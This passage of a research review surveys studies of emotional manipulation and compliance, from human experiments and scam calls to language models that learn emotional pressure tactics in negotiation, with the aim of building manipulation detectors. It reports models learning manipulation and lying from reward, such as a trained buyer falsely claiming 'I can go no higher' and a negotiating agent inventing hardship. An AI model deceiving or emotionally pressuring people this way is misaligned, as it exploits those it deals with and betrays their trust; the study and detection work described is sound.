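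Only part of the original pattern was therefore replicated. Geertzema also noticed that some shoppers were badly startled while others turned round calmly, and so considered the technique erratic.

### Replication with a quiz

Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), in *Mindlessly Polite*, replaced the scare with a quiz and tested changes from bad to good emotion and from good to bad. They gave 80 visitors to a German university library five general-knowledge questions, either easy or hard. Half the participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, as they would expect. The other half learned at the end that the quiz paid only for wrong answers, so those who had done well were suddenly disappointed and those who had done badly were suddenly pleased.

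On the way to another room, all but one participant met a student collecting signatures. Her petition demanded that students be allowed to choose which public transport to take to university, which they already were. The people whose fortunes had reversed were more likely to sign (28 of 40, compared with 17 of 39 in the control group) and less likely to question the petition. They also remembered less about it and about the student. The order of the emotions made no significant difference.

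A second experiment, with 41 students and a male petitioner, had similar results. After a reversal, 10 of 19 signed, compared with 4 of 21 in the control group.

Both experiments replicated the increase in compliance, but neither measured its size precisely. The difference in the first was 26 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 47 by a standard calculation. In the second, the range was from almost nothing to about 60. Two of the second experiment's main results, for signatures and for questions, were significant only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Compliance in the control groups also differed by about 25 points, from 44 per cent in the first experiment to 19 per cent in the second, although the petition was the same. The change of petitioner and the new group of students may have mattered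 as much as the emotional reversal.

The second experiment also measured mood before the quiz and again after the encounter with the petitioner. People who had experienced only success felt better than before, and those who had experienced only failure felt worse. People who had experienced a reversal felt about the same as at the start. Software that compared these two measurements of their mood would have found nothing unusual, so a detector would need to detect the swing as it happens.

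### Emotion or surprise

Emotion may not cause the effect at all. Since both orders worked, Kaczmarek and Steffens suspected that the violated expectation was what mattered, because someone still puzzling over a strange payout has less attention left for a petition. *Mind full or mindful* (2019) tested this idea in three experiments with 163 participants in total. A simple violation of expectations produced a pattern comparable to that of an emotional reversal, and so did keeping people's minds busy with something else. In the third experiment, an emotional reversal turned people's attention inward, which made them more compliant.

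If surprise or distraction is enough to increase compliance, a chatbot could get the same effect with a confusing change to a price or a long, complicated explanation, and an emotion tracker would miss it.

Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, proposed that saying yes is also a way of ending uncertainty. They gave 120 students a questionnaire about how much they disliked ambiguity. A young woman then asked some of the students whether they had lost their wallet, holding up one that wasn't theirs, before asking for help with a university anniversary. The scare increased the number of hours offered only by students who strongly disliked ambiguity. The difference between the two kinds of student in whether they agreed to help at all was not statistically significant. Some students may simply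 have wanted to be nice to the woman because she had just tried to return a lost wallet.

Folwarczny, Kaczmarek and colleagues also challenged the original account in *Emotional see-saw affects rationality of decision-making*, arguing that the reversal impairs metacognition, people's ability to monitor and judge their own thinking. In all these explanations, the person agrees without properly weighing the request, but they imply different things for a detector to look for.

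### Interrogators, bill collectors and negotiating teams

The interrogation tactic that inspired these experiments is also used outside films. Dolinski cites the Polish writer Gustaw Herling-Grudziński's account of Soviet interrogations, in which prisoners began to incriminate themselves and their friends after a kind officer took over from a torturer. In *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence* (1991), Anat Rafaeli and Robert Sutton studied criminal interrogators and bill collectors through interviews and observation. They found that one person can create the contrast alone. A collector can be harsh and then kind, or can stay kind throughout while warning the debtor about a much nastier colleague.

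A chatbot could easily switch tone itself or present itself as the customer's friend against a strict "billing department". In the second case, its own messages might stay warm throughout, so a detector that tracked only the chatbot's displayed emotion would not detect a reversal.

Rafaeli and Sutton's work is good evidence that professionals use emotional contrast, but without a control group it can't show how much the contrast increases the money collected or the number of confessions. In studies of negotiating teams that pair a tough member with a friendly one, at least those before Sinaceur and colleagues' experiments, people may have conceded to the friendly negotiator because the terms had improved rather than because of the emotional contrast.

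### From the street to a chat window

A chatbot cannot startle people with anything sudden and physical, like a whistle or a hand on the shoulder. It can only frighten them with words, which they can read at their own pace and reread. In most of the experiments, the person making the request also stood in front of the participant, and refusing someone face to face is awkward and much harder than closing a chat window.

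The experiment most similar to a conversation with a chatbot took place by telephone. As Dolinski describes it, a woman claiming to work for a telecommunications company told people either that they owed a considerable sum or that they were due a large refund. She then told half of them that the computer had confused them with another customer of the same surname. Finally, she said that the company was testing its sound quality and asked them to move the receiver to their other ear. Few people complied in the control group, or when the debt or refund still stood. Many more complied after being told of the mistake, whether the original news had been bad or good.

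A customer-service chatbot could follow almost the same script, so words alone may be enough to increase compliance. But moving a telephone receiver takes almost no effort, and the other requests were also small, such as a few minutes for a survey or some spare change. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a false alarm could get someone to hand over savings or medical records.

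Delays between messages could weaken the effect in chat. When Spiewak (2002) delayed the request by about two minutes, until participants had left the building, fear-then-relief did not work at all. Chat users often take longer than that to reply. A chatbot can avoid the delay by putting the reassurance and the request in the same message, as long as the user reads it straight away.

The smoke-alarm conversation also differs from these experiments because the customer's relief partly depended on buying the alarm. He could "stop worrying" because the shop had one to sell him, whereas the jaywalker was safe whether or not he filled in the questionnaire. The conversation is closer to an ordinary fear appeal, in which the frightening message comes with a solution, as in health messages that move from fear to hope. The compliance experiments apply more directly to a chatbot that announces a problem,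 says there isn't one after all, and then asks for something unrelated.

A transcript would show the two most important features of that sequence, a sharp reversal of emotion and a request right after it. It needs timestamps, because a request two seconds after the good news is very different from one the next morning. The detector should also record who raised the alarm and who called it off, because a chatbot that invents a threat can choose when to remove it. A bank's chatbot passing on a real fraud alert usually cannot control when the alert ends.

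Another clue could be that the user stops asking questions. In the whistle experiment, the share of people who questioned an empty reason fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent. If a user had been querying every charge and then accepted a vague one without comment just after a scare, the conversation would deserve a closer look. This is weak evidence on its own, though, because people also stop asking questions when they are satisfied.

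## Recorded human negotiations and scams

Recorded conversations show what people do when they choose their own words. They also preserve whole sequences, including the stretches in which nobody is frightened or angry. But they can't show what caused a concession. If a buyer sounds annoyed and the seller then cuts the price, the annoyance may have prompted the cut, or the seller may have been about to make it anyway.

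Most of the recorded negotiations that researchers have analysed for emotion are role-plays for course credit or small payments, so they are only partly natural. Scam calls are some of the clearest examples of manipulation available because the caller really is trying to steal money.

### Displeasure before a fairer offer

*Take the Right Turn* (Griessmair and Gettinger, 2020) analysed 60 negotiations from Inspire, a website used for teaching and research. The researchers randomly chose 30 that ended in a deal and 30 that failed. In each negotiation, one person played a buyer of bicycle parts and the other a supplier, and either could break off and look for another partner. Across all 60, the participants exchanged 487 offers with accompanying messages.

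Before bargaining, participants rated how much each possible term was worth to them, so the researchers could calculate how much any offer favoured the person making it. The researchers defined the turning point as the offer at which this imbalance fell most sharply.

To measure emotion, the researchers asked raters to sort the messages into piles that seemed emotionally alike. A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling then placed messages close together if raters had often put them in the same pile. This produced three dimensions: how pleased the writer was with progress, how warm or hostile they were, and how deferential or domineering they were.

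The table shows scores for two negotiators, A and B, over four consecutive messages. Depending on the measure, a higher score means the writer is more pleased, the writer is more deferential, or the offer is more lopsided.

| | A's earlier offer | B's reply | A's turning-point offer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, deal reached | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Pleasure, no deal | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
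| Deference, deal reached | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Deference, no deal | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Imbalance, deal reached | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Imbalance, no deal | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

In both groups, B typically sounded displeased just before A made a much fairer offer, and larger drops in pleasure went with larger improvements in fairness. But where the talks later failed, B also became more domineering. The paper gives the example of a negotiator who, after calling a proposal "unacceptable", can add either that a respected company like theirs expects better or that the two sides can solve the problem together. Successful negotiators stayed about as warm as before when they complained, although Griessmair and Gettinger had predicted that they would become warmer.

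B matched the fairer offer in the negotiations that reached a deal but demanded more in the others, where the imbalance rose from 0.49 to 0.67.

This fits the laboratory finding that anger about an offer works better than anger at a person, but it doesn't prove that B's tone decided the outcome. The pairs that later failed to reach a deal were already less pleased and more hostile before B replied, so a bad relationship could explain both the domineering tone and the lack of a deal. Griessmair and Gettinger acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they didn't experimentally vary anything.

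Their method would also be hard to use in a live monitor, because the turning point is the largest fall in imbalance over the whole negotiation, which can't be identified until the negotiation ends. The researchers picked equal numbers of successes and failures, so the sample can't show how common either pattern is.

For a detector, the similarity between the groups matters more than the difference. Displeasure followed by a concession was typical of these negotiators whether or not they reached a deal, and scripted anger produces the same sequence in bargaining experiments. A rule that flagged this sequence would probably flag a lot of ordinary bargaining.

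### Emotion in chats about camping supplies

*Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) studied a much larger set of 1,030 text chats among 846 people in the United States. Each pair played campsite neighbours dividing up extra packages of food, water and firewood. Afterwards, they rated how satisfied they were with the result and how much they liked the other person.

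The researchers measured emotion in three ways. They counted emoticons, counted words that appear on standard lists of emotional vocabulary, and used T5, a language model trained to recognize emotion in tweets, to score every message for joy, love, sadness, fear, anger and surprise. They then tested how much each measure improved on predictions based only on age, education, gender, ethnicity and personality. The table shows the share of the variation in people's ratings that each set of information explained.

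| Information used | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and demographics | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| The same, plus emotional words | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| The same, plus emoticons | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| The same, plus T5 scores | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The T5 scores therefore explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in satisfaction and 16 more in liking. Most of the gain came from the rater's own emotions, and a smaller part from their partner's. This improves on personality alone, but at least four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

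The analysis also ignored the order of emotions. Chawla and colleagues added up each person's emotion scores over the whole chat, so a conversation that began warmly and ended in anger could get the same total as one that began in anger and ended warmly. The study shows that emotion in text carries some information about how people feel afterwards, but it did not test whether the trajectory does.

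Satisfaction is a poor measure of fair treatment. The experiments on becoming angry showed that people can concede more to someone and still think better of them, so a skilled manipulator might leave people satisfied.

T5 also made mistakes. The words most strongly associated with messages it labelled as angry were "cold", "no", "need", "thirsty" and "hungry", so it could have labelled someone as angry for politely explaining that they needed firewood because the nights were cold. Training on tweets had not prepared T5 well for conversations about camping, and a detector moved from one kind of conversation to another could make similar errors.

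### Anger in disputes

Later work preserved the order in which emotions occurred. In *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), 4,061 people from more than 75 countries took part in a dispute between the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer, who wanted the jersey for a sick nephew, believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed it was the right one and that the sale was final. Each had also heard that the other had posted nasty reviews. They could settle the refund, the reviews and any apology, or walk away.

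GPT-4o scored each message from 0 to 1 for anger, compassion, sadness, joy, fear and surprise, taking the earlier messages into account. Buyers usually began angrier than sellers. In disputes that broke down, the sellers responded with anger and the buyers grew angrier still. When the two sides reached agreement, the sellers had not returned the anger, and the buyers calmed down. Software that tracked only one of the two people would miss this difference in how they responded to each other.

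About 18 per cent of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent of the camping negotiations. Hale and colleagues link this to anger, which can signal a limit in a deal but is more likely to provoke retaliation in a dispute, where people already feel wronged. A detector for a customer-service chatbot might need to interpret anger differently when a customer is buying something than when they are complaining about it.

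Emotion scores accounted for almost half of the variation in how people felt about the process and their partner in 406 of the disputes. That is a lot for a formula that used nothing else from the conversation, but the researchers had built the formula from those same disputes. In a harder test, they built a formula from half of the disputes between Americans and applied it to other disputes. Averaged over the feelings they measured, it explained 24 per cent of the variation in the remaining American disputes, 14 per cent in disputes between Mexicans and 5 per cent in disputes between South Africans.

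GPT-4o may have misread the South Africans' emotions, or those emotions may have played a different part in the disputes. Hale and colleagues had no independent human labels to help distinguish these explanations. Either would make it harder to use one detection threshold for everyone. Their collection also includes roughly 750 disputes between a person and GPT-4, which could be useful for studying chatbots, but they didn't include these in the emotion analysis.

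### Fear and friendliness in scam calls

Victims rarely record the calls in which they lose money. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) instead uses YouTube videos made by scam baiters, who pretend to be gullible to waste scammers' time. The researchers transcribed and cleaned 341 calls, removing the parts after the baiter revealed the trick. The scammers thought they were talking to real victims.

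Software sorted the scammers' remarks into 50 topics. To work out the usual order of a call, the researchers then used a hidden Markov model, which infers a small number of underlying stages from a sequence of observations. Most types of scam had the same broad structure: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money.

Wood and colleagues describe the emotions at each stage most fully for social security number scams, in which the scammer poses as an American official and claims that someone has used the target's identity to commit crimes. The greeting was relatively cheerful. Fear was concentrated in the explanation of the pretext, where the scammer asked about identity theft and told stories of an abandoned car containing blood and drugs. The scammer also expressed anger at this stage, often to stop the target from asking questions ("Do not interrupt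 me in between") or to threaten a police visit.

Friendly chat tended to occur close to the request for payment in three of the four main types of scam. The overall course therefore resembles that of the smoke-alarm conversation. Scammers also reassured their targets more directly: "There is no need to worry because I'm here to help you."

The evidence is weaker for the friendly stage than for the fear. Scammers may chat to win trust or distract people from the payment, but scam baiters also change the subject on purpose, especially when the scammer is about to ask for money. Wood and colleagues think both probably happened.

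Scammers also sounded less emotional overall than the baiters. A calm manner suits someone impersonating an official, and the baiters were partly performing for an audience. Even so, a detector that looked only for strong emotion could flag the target instead of the scammer. The software analyzed only text, so it would have missed a shout or a trembling voice. Some of the fear it detected may have come from the subject, since a real police officer describing the same crime would use many of the same words.

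Because the baiters were acting, these calls are weak evidence of what real targets feel. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) provides limited evidence on this. Fear was the most common main emotion overall, at 50 per cent in scams built around paid tasks and 36 per cent in those built around payments. The groups were so small that the study reports the differences as purely descriptive.

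### Predicting a scammer's next step

If scams follow a script, software might be able to warn people before the scammer asks for money. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PreScam* on 11,573 conversations reconstructed from reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization. They started with 177,989 reports and used one language model to find those that described several exchanges. Another model divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement and termination (the decisive stage, such as a demand for payment), and labelled the scammer's actions with techniques such as "fear and intimidation" and "urgency and scarcity".

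The researchers tested whether models could detect when the final stage was about to begin. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a moment just before the final stage as riskier than an earlier moment, so guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the task, scored 83.4 per cent. A formula that used only the number of rounds so far scored 77.6 per cent, so most of BERT's advantage over guessing could be achieved without using the text. Large language models without special training scored between 63 and 70 per cent, which was worse than the formula.

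Warnings also tended to come late. When Sun and colleagues set every method to raise false alarms at 10 per cent of the earlier moments, BERT's first warning came an average of 1.5 turns before the final stage. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, at about two turns. These false alarms were warnings issued too early in real scams, so their rate doesn't measure how often the models would accuse an honest person.

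Models did better at predicting what the scammer would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 79 per cent of the scammers' remaining actions when it could make any number of predictions, and 64 per cent when it had to make exactly as many predictions as there were actions left. The best results for predicting the psychological techniques behind the actions were lower, at 60 and 51 per cent. These models were all from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

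The way Sun and colleagues built the collection may make scams look more obviously manipulative than they would to a live monitor. Their instructions required every round of the engagement stage to contain at least one psychological technique. The model merged exchanges without one into neighbouring rounds or moved them elsewhere, so much of the small talk probably disappeared. People also wrote the reports afterwards, when many knew they had been dealing with a scammer and could see which remarks had mattered.

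*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 102,054 reports from the same source into 18 scenarios, such as fake job offers and unpaid toll notices, and found that different scenarios relied on different combinations of techniques. About three-quarters of the scams used at least two techniques. Each additional technique was associated with a 26 per cent increase in expected losses, although people who had lost more may have written fuller reports, giving the researchers more techniques to find. A fake job offer may begin with excitement and a toll notice with alarm, so a detector built to recognise only one emotional course would miss many scams.

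### Emotion tied to a request

Emotion alone is unlikely to separate scams from ordinary bargaining. Negotiators become displeased before the other side concedes, people in disputes provoke each other to anger, and scammers can sound calm. It looks more promising to consider emotion together with the stage of the conversation and the request being made. In a scam call, for example, the caller may frighten someone while explaining a problem, give instructions for solving it, then ask for money. But this conclusion comes from comparing phone calls with typed negotiations, and researchers measured emotion differently in the two. None of these studies tested the combination of emotion, stage and request on honest sales calls.

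Some honest calls would be hard to distinguish from scams even with information about the stage. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a bank employee calls a customer about a suspicious payment and asks for the customer's name and the last four digits of the account number. Wood and colleagues describe scammers asking for the last four digits of a social security number to sound official. Both callers explain an alarming problem and then offer help. They differ in what they ask for next and in whether they are who they say they are.

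*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similarly difficult distinction. It used 571 Korean calls in which scammers impersonated prosecutors, together with harmless conversations in which a genuine police officer issued a summons. Both involve authority and a worrying legal matter. The researchers trained small language models to recognize a scam, predict the scammer's next remark and explain its purpose. The best model classified 98 per cent of the examples correctly.

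Three commercial models without this training wrongly flagged, on average, nearly half of the harmless conversations, compared with about 2 per cent for the best trained model. The commercial models' false alarms averaged 24 per cent of all the examples, half of which were harmless. Learning how scams usually unfold probably helped the trained model, but it may also have learned incidental differences between the scam and harmless conversations. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much emotion contributed.

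They also played a simulated scam call to volunteers, who knew it might be fraudulent, and asked them at each stage how suspicious they were. Among those who got no AI warnings, average suspicion fell from 5.07 when the caller introduced a fake case to 4.13 when the caller set up a "recorded investigation", then rose to 5.23 when the caller asked for financial information. The group had only about 30 people, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that people may notice the request more than the build-up to it.

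*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) comes closest to testing a detector on honest sales calls. Its detector keeps a running summary of a conversation and uses it to judge each new development. It found 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 ordinary chats. When the same language model was given only the last six messages, it raised no false alarms but found just 61 per cent of the scams, so the earlier parts of a conversation contain useful evidence.

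Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harmless conversations that opened the way a scam might, including bank alerts, approaches from recruiters and haggling over second-hand goods. The detector wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6 per cent, but none of the haggling or recruitment conversations. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only about ten conversations of each kind. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of such conversations would still have about a one in ten chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

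The detector judged the content of a conversation as a whole, so its results can't show whether emotion helped. Checking facts outside the conversation did reduce false alarms. One component looked up whether phone numbers, links and email addresses belonged to the company the sender claimed to represent. Without it, the detector found just as many scams, but its false alarms on the 150 ordinary chats rose from 4 to 10.

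## Simulations in which language models bargain with emotion

Recordings contain only the emotional sequences that people happened to use. When both negotiators are language models, researchers can run thousands of negotiations, vary the emotions each time and keep the sequences that earn the most. This shows whether a computer will find an effective sequence without anyone choosing it.

### How EvoEmo selects emotions

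Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, built a system that gives an AI buyer one of seven emotional labels at each turn of a negotiation: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. If the label is anger, for example, the system adds a line about feeling angry to the model's prompt, and the model writes its next message accordingly.

A table of probabilities determines which emotion label comes next. It has a row for each of the seven possible current emotions and a column for each of the seven possible next ones, so each row adds up to 100 per cent. The row for happiness might give a 60 per cent chance of staying happy, 30 per cent of turning sad and 10 per cent of turning angry. The table and a setting that controls how varied the model's wording is together form a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do next.

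The search for a good policy imitates natural selection. It starts with a group of policies based on random sequences of emotions. The buyer negotiates with each policy, and the software calculates a reward:

R = α × b / (1 + log e) if there is a deal, and R = 0 if there isn't

Here, b is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the seller's asking price and the seller's cost, e is the number of turns, and α is a scaling constant. Policies with higher rewards are more likely to contribute to the next generation. The software joins parts of their emotional sequences, changes a few emotions at random and updates the probability tables to match. It also carries over some of the best policies unchanged.

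Suppose a seller asks $120 for a lamp that cost $80, and the buyer gets it for $100. The buyer has captured half the gap, so b is 0.5. With α set to 1 and natural logarithms, the reward is 0.18 if the deal takes six turns and 0.14 if it takes twelve. Doubling the number of turns therefore reduces the buyer's reward by about a fifth. Lying carries no penalty, because the formula doesn't take into account whether the buyer's messages are true.

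Long and colleagues tested the system on 20 scenarios from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations over classified advertisements. The items were electronics, furniture, vehicles and rented homes, priced from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, which made nine pairings. The sellers had no emotional instructions. The researchers compared the EvoEmo buyers with buyers that also had no emotional instructions and with buyers that kept to one emotion throughout. They ran 2,700 negotiations in total.

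In all nine pairings, EvoEmo buyers saved more on average than both kinds of comparison buyer, reached a deal almost every time, and took fewer turns. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often paid less than buyers with no emotional instructions, but their negotiations broke down more often than those of buyers with a fixed positive emotion. The most effective emotion depended on the seller. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini barely responded to any fixed emotion. Detection therefore can't rely on an optimised AI system showing one characteristic emotional trajectory, because the best trajectory depends on the other party.

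The policies' average savings rose from 11.4 per cent after one generation to 35.4 per cent after three and 41.7 per cent after five, then levelled off. The paper defines savings in two ways, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

The comparison favoured EvoEmo, however. The researchers optimised its policies against the same opponents they later used for testing, but did not optimise the comparison buyers. The search also adjusted how varied the model's wording was, which could account for some of the gain. And no comparison buyer expressed the same emotions in a random order, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a good sequence from the benefit of showing several emotions.

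In one transcript of two models bargaining, the buyer haggles over a $120 chandelier. It sighs that its budget is tight, then says tearfully that it would "have to skip meals this month", and thanks the seller with delight when they settle at $100. Language models don't eat, and the hardship seems to be invented. If the seller were a person, this would be manipulation by trickery.

Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through the optimisation, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. But they optimised only the buyers, so this explanation doesn't fit their design. The models more likely had already learned such threats from human writing about selling.

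### Learning from stored negotiations

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, included the missing comparison with random emotions. It collected 8,000 negotiations between language models in each of four settings, with one side following random sequences of emotions, and learned from them which emotion tended to work well at which point in a negotiation. EvoEmo's table picks the next emotion from the current one, whereas EmoDistill also uses how the bargaining is going. A second stage trained a small model to express the chosen emotion in an effective message.

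In the debt setting, an AI creditor presses a debtor to pay sooner. The other settings concern waiting times for disaster rescue, dates for surgery and a student's bedtime. The table shows how far, as a percentage, each policy moved the other side from its opening position towards the AI's target. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Policy | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
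| Large model, no emotional instructions | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Large model, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Large model, learned choice of emotion | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, learned choice and wording | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, learned wording without emotion | 38.4 | 64.2 | 23.7 | 45.9 |

The debt results are the best evidence here that software can optimise a sequence of emotions. Showing emotions at random raised the score from 5.0 to 40.6, so much of the benefit came from showing any emotion at all. Choosing emotions to suit the moment added another 23 points.

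The results in the other settings are less encouraging. Learning which emotion to choose, without learning how to word it, led to worse results than giving no emotional instructions in the rescue and surgery settings. In the rescue setting, the small model did about twice as well when the researchers removed emotion. Each score comes from only 20 test scenarios. The spread of the rescue scores suggests that outcomes were nearly all or nothing. If so, 15, 5 and 30 per cent correspond to success in three, one and six scenarios.

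The debt policy worked against two models that had not taken part in the training negotiations, scoring 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. It scored only 13.3 against Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model. Long and colleagues did not test the policy on people, and since it can fail against another language model, its success against a person is far from assured.

### Angry buyers who refuse to buy

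The third simulation, *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), tested steady emotions on a larger scale and without any learning. Five language models negotiated over 350 consumer products, from groceries to houses. The buyer and the seller were each assigned one of six emotions, which made 36 combinations. The same model played both sides, so neither had an advantage in ability. All five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were well behind the best available in 2026.

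The table shows how the negotiations ended for four of the buyer's emotions, and the seller's average price cut per round as a share of the retail price.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer rejected | No decision | Price cut per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 13% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 8% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 6% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 5% |

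Angry buyers got the largest concessions but almost never bought anything. Happy buyers reached by far the most deals, with smaller concessions. Fearful buyers fell in between. They closed only 3.5 per cent of negotiations, but on those deals they got an average of 17.4 per cent off the retail price, compared with 10.1 per cent for happy buyers.

The deal rates look low partly because Luca and colleagues gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost in half the negotiations, to see whether the models would recognise that no acceptable deal existed. In the other half, where a deal was possible, happy buyers probably reached one more than 50% of the time, while angry buyers would still have reached one less than 1% of the time.

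The difference in concessions is also smaller in total than per round. Sellers cut their prices nearly three times as much per round for angry buyers, but those negotiations lasted about 6 turns on average, compared with nearly 14 for happy buyers. Multiplying the cut per round by the length suggests that the total cut was only about a quarter larger for angry buyers.

The buyer model decided whether to accept, reject or continue, so the instruction to be angry changed the buyer's own decisions as well as its effect on the seller. Angry buyers turned sellers down even though the sellers were cutting their prices. The prompt for anger also told the model to "respond firmly" and to resist aggressive requests for discounts, but this wording probably doesn't explain the rejections, because Luca and colleagues got much the same deal rates when they gave the models only the name of the emotion.

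### Where models and people agree

Some of these results match the experiments on people. Human sellers also concede more to an angry buyer than to a happy one, and people are less likely to close a deal with someone who shows negative emotion. EvoEmo's buyers did better when their emotions changed than when they stayed angry, and so did the negotiators studied by Filipowicz and colleagues who turned from happy to angry.

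The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a new group of human participants would be. Language models learn from human writing, including stories of haggling, sales manuals and negotiation advice. Long and colleagues suggest in *EvoEmo* that emotional words influence the other model because its training text links them to particular stances and actions. A seller model could therefore lower its price after an angry message without fearing the loss of the sale, because that is how such scenes usually go in writing.

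The experiments also measured different things. Van Kleef's simulated buyer made the same offers whether its messages were angry or happy, so any difference in concessions had to come from the seller's response. In *Deal Me Maybe*, the emotional instruction could change the offers, the arguments and the decision to walk away. Unexpectedly, angry sellers cut their own prices faster than sellers with any other emotion.

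Insults also seem to affect language models differently from people, who concede less to someone who is angry with them personally than to someone who is happy with them. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models buy from a seller instructed to insult and threaten them. In the deals it closed, GPT-5.4 captured 14 per cent of the possible savings against this seller, compared with 44 per cent against an ordinary seller and 42 per cent against one that begged. The result for insults is hard to interpret because a model playing a nasty seller may also hold out for more money.

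*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that models expressed more anger than people in the basketball-jersey dispute. It compared 248 human conversations with 250 simulated ones from each of four models, whose personalities and priorities were matched to those of the human participants. GPT-4.1 expressed about 1.6 times as much anger as people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 2.3 times as much. The course of the anger also varied less across simulated conversations than across human ones. A detector trained on simulated negotiations might therefore be tuned to anger that is stronger and more uniform than in real conversations.

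None of these simulations can show how a person would respond. People may discount emotion they know is simulated. They may also retaliate later, which a model can't do if its conversation ends with the deal. An emotional policy that works on models could fail on people or work better on them.

### Pressure learned from reward

The simulations show that an AI system can learn an emotional policy from reward alone. In EvoEmo and EmoDistill, the designers supplied a list of emotions and a measure of success, and the software found combinations that raised the score. No one instructed either system to manipulate the other side or specified which sequence of emotions to use.

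The list was still a large hint, because it made emotion one of the few things the software could adjust. Other training experiments supplied no such list. Liu and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to buy products, rewarding it for the share of the possible savings it captured and penalizing it for exceeding its budget or breaking the format rules. They instructed it to get the lowest price it could, without mentioning emotion or pressure.

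The model's behaviour changed in four phases. It first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then refused to deal, so it raised its opening offers until they agreed to deal. Finally, it lowered its offers again, but its messages were now persuasive enough to keep sellers negotiating. About nine in ten negotiations where a deal was possible ended in a deal. In the deals it closed, the model captured 84 per cent of the possible savings, up from 24 per cent before training.

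Some of that persuasion relied on false claims. In one test, the model had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne. It opened at $10, worked up to $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The reward depended on the price, which the false claim helped to lower.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured this kind of change more directly. They trained a small model to maximise its profit in bargaining, and another model rated its honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest). Training made the model a stronger negotiator and a less honest one, although the reward took no account of honesty. Even without this training, five models averaged only between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side.

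Higher earnings can come from simple haggling as well as from emotional or deceptive messages. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling task. One change was that, as a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent before training. A business that noticed its sales agent earning more would have to read the conversations to find out why.

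Reading the agent's instructions might not reveal an emotional policy. The instructions might cover only selling, while any such policy would be in the model's learned parameters, where neither the company nor an outside monitor could simply look it up.

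## Experiments in which AI tried to influence people

Several research groups have had chatbots try to change what real people believed, chose or did. The chatbots often succeeded, but those that used more manipulative tactics were not consistently more effective. Much of the influence came from friendly or factual messages that would hardly register as emotional pressure.

### Adding manipulative tactics to a hidden goal

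Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they gave their opinion of a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safer fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that can leave people groggy and a slower, gentler one.

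The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. Some talked for at least five turns to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and was told to pursue it with manipulative tactics. Others talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or make things up. The rest used no AI and turned over cards with one-sided arguments, so the comparison measures the chatbots' effect beyond that of one-sided information.

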